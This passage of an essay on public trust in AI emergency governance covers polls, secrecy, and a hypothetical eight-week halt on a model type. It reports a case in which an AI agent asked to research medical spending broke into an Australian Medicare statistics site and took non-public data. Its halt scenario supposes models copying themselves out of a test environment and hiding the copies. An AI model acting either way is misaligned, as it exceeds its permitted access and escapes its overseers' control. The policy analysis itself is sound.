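People can consistently want more regulation from a government they distrust. A woman who thinks the police are useless may still want them to come when someone breaks into her house. She can see the police as legitimate without trusting them. Some people may also distrust the government on AI because it has done so little.

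Partisanship affects these figures too. In Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026), the share of Democrats with little or no confidence in the government to regulate AI rose from 54% in 2024 to 74% in February 2026, after Donald Trump returned to office. Among Republicans it fell from 70% to 61%. The next change of president may well reverse these shifts, whatever the government does about AI.

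American experts in an AI emergency would therefore start with much less public confidence than health officials had in 2020. Since only one person in 20 has much confidence in the government on AI, there is little specific support to lose. But they could still lose the widespread public belief that somebody should be in control of AI.

### Secrecy, company experts and late disclosure

People resented the Federal Reserve's emergency loans partly because the Fed kept the borrowers' names secret. An AI agency would have stronger reasons for secrecy. Epidemiologists can publish their models without making a virus more dangerous, but if testers published the exact instructions that made an AI model help design a weapon, anyone could use them. Wilkinson and colleagues also recommend back-channels between governments, partly because these are away from political pressure and scrutiny. Such channels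 could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding, but they would make it harder for citizens to know who agreed to what.

The agency would also depend on the companies it was supposed to control, because private developers hold most of the information about what AI systems can do and how they fail, and their engineers understand those systems best. In Pew Research Center's survey, 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop and use AI responsibly. British people also trust company scientists less than government ones. If engineers from one company advised the agency to stop a rival's model, even sound advice would look like an attack on a competitor.

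An Australian case shows how this dependence can delay a response. In June 2026 OpenAI had asked an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks by itself, to research medical spending. The agent broke into an official website for statistics on Medicare, the public health insurance program. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from documents released in parliament:

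- **19 June:** The agent breaks in and retrieves both public and non-public data.
- **12 August:** By this date, OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident after reviewing billions of agent runs.
- **10 September:** OpenAI emails an address that the agency responsible for Medicare uses for security tips from the public.
- **11 September:** The agency's staff notice the email, almost 36 hours after it arrived.
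- **15 September:** They confirm that the website has a security flaw.

The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute only learned of the breach nine days after the email, about three months after the breach happened. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese still called the breach "fundamentally unacceptable", according to Fortune's *'Expressed my disappointment'* (2026).

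Under the Chatham House plan, an AI institute would help lead the response to a crisis, but no preset trigger can work if nobody reports the event to the institute. OpenAI took nearly a month to tell Australia after recording the incident, and the government then took more than a week to tell its own experts. None of the sources includes a poll on whether the breach changed Australians' trust. According to Information Age, the breach gave the government another argument for a planned AI safety law, so a badly handled incident may increase support for regulation even if it embarrasses the regulator.

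### Success that nobody sees

If a halt works, the disaster doesn't happen, and the public sees only the halt's downsides. Health officials have the same problem, but in 2020 people could see full hospitals abroad and compare countries that had different rules. A worldwide halt on an AI model would allow no such comparison.

Suppose a citizen thinks there is a 30% chance that a model is truly dangerous, and that a dangerous model would cause a disaster half the time if not stopped. Experts halt the model, which makes a disaster impossible, and eight quiet weeks follow. Those weeks would have been quiet whether or not the model was dangerous, so her estimate should stay at 30%. But if she forgets the effect of the halt, she will treat the quiet as evidence that the model was safe and lower her estimate to about 18%. After several successful halts, she might conclude that the experts are always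 raising false alarms.

The benefit of prevention was unusually easy to see in the WannaCry cyberattack of May 2017. The malware infected more than 200,000 computers in a day through a flaw that Microsoft had fixed two months earlier. Many British hospitals had not installed the fix and had to cancel appointments, so organizations that had installed it could see what they had avoided.

An AI agency could create a similar comparison on purpose by letting independent testers run the halted model in a secure laboratory and publish what it did. This would give the public some evidence of the danger, though it would not show that a disaster had been likely outside the laboratory.

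### The cost of doing nothing

A government that does too little can also lose support, as Sweden's may have early in the pandemic. In the poll that Ortutay and Sanders describe, 67% of Americans disapproved of how Trump had handled AI and 64% thought it was developing too fast. Stephanie Stewart, a teacher in Utah, told them that the government's policy was to let companies "do whatever they want".

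However, people who support action in a poll may not accept the sacrifices it requires. Lundgren and Tallberg's respondents could choose safety without giving anything up, and about half of Americans also think it is very important for the government to promote innovation. A halt that closed somebody's business would be a much harder test of their preference for safety.

Visible competence might build support instead of using it up. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre was new when WannaCry struck, but Wilkinson and colleagues report that its technical credibility allowed it to coordinate the response, and they cite this as evidence that a crisis can give expert bodies more authority. The case shows that hospitals and companies accepted the center's lead, which matters most in the first stage of an AI emergency, but it doesn't show that the public came to trust the center more. An independent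 researcher, rather than the center, also stopped the attack from spreading by buying an internet address.

The most serious argument for expert rule is that a country that fails in the first emergency may have no later stages to manage. Invented numbers can illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a country has a 90% chance of getting through the first emergency without a closed expert order and a 95% chance with one. If it gets through with public support intact, it has an 80% chance of managing the later stages. Without the order, its chance of managing both is therefore 72%. The order is worth giving as long as it leaves the chance of managing the later stages above about 76%. If the danger is so great that the country has only a 50% chance without the order, but still 95% with it, the order is worth giving even if the later chance falls to 43%.

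The calculation favors acting, but it favors secrecy only if secrecy makes the first emergency easier to survive. An open order that would work equally well and lose less public support is better, however great the danger.

A short transition would make lost support matter less in some ways and more in others. Governments might make all the important decisions within a few months, while they still had the rise in trust that often comes early in a crisis. But if the transition took three years and lost trust took ten to return, it would return too late to help with any of the later decisions.

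### A hypothetical eight-week halt

Suppose testers at a country's AI security institute discover that models of a certain type can copy themselves out of a secure test environment and hide the copies. The law allows the institute's director to halt all training and use of that type for eight weeks while engineers look for a fix. Some hospitals use one of these models to draft X-ray reports. The director could give the order in two ways.

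| | Closed order | Open order |
|---|---|---|
| Start | Monday night | Monday night |
| Reasons | "National security" | A public summary the same night, including how sure the testers are and what would end the halt. Only a judge and a legislative committee see the dangerous details. |
| Legislature | No vote | Must confirm the halt within 14 days, or it lapses |
| Exemptions | One company keeps its model running under an unexplained defense contract | The rules are the same for every company and for the government's own systems |
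| End | A one-line announcement | Independent testers publish how often the models escaped before and after the fix |

Both orders stop the models equally fast and require officials to check only a few companies. Compliance would probably be similar during the first two weeks, except that some engineers might refuse to report breaches of an order they thought was rigged. But the open order could fail in the third week if legislators saw that nothing had happened and let it lapse.

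After eight weeks of typing her own reports, a radiologist goes back to using the model. Under the closed order, she knows that she lost many evenings and that one company never had to stop. Under the open order, she can read that the models escaped in, say, 12 of 40 tests before the fix and in none afterwards. Six months later, the government asks the legislature for permanent monitoring of data centers, and her representative wants to know what voters think.

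Equal application is the best-supported difference between the two orders, given how quickly confidence in the British government fell after news of Dominic Cummings's lockdown trip. But Cummings was one man who took a trip that many people had denied themselves. It is a guess that an exemption for a company, which few people might even hear about, would cause the same anger.

Some evidence supports publishing reasons. In the vaccine experiments, admitting uncertainty did little harm, while openness about drawbacks increased trust but reduced acceptance. The director could therefore probably admit that the testers were only 70% sure without losing much support, but a frank estimate of hospital delays might make the halt less popular. We don't know whether people would react to an AI halt as they did to a vaccine.

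A legislative vote after 14 days, like Pennsylvania's 21-day limit, does not delay the start of the halt. The idea that it would increase public support is mostly a guess, because the evidence that fair procedure causes compliance is disputed.

The independent test results are the most direct answer to the problem of invisible success, but they have the least evidence behind them. None of the evidence from 2008 or 2020 shows how people react when they can inspect a disaster that experts prevented. The results could also do harm if the models never escaped in the published tests, because the public would conclude, perhaps rightly, that the halt had been a mistake.

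Even if the closed order lost more support, nobody knows how much that would affect the later vote on monitoring, because the main studies of trust and compliance did not follow people from one crisis into another. A survey experiment using Lundgren and Tallberg's method could test part of this by showing people pairs of halts that differ in their reasons, exemptions and legislative votes, then asking whether they would support permanent monitoring. Lundgren and Tallberg compared governments with companies and national with international rules, but did not ask people to choose between an expert agency and an elected legislature.
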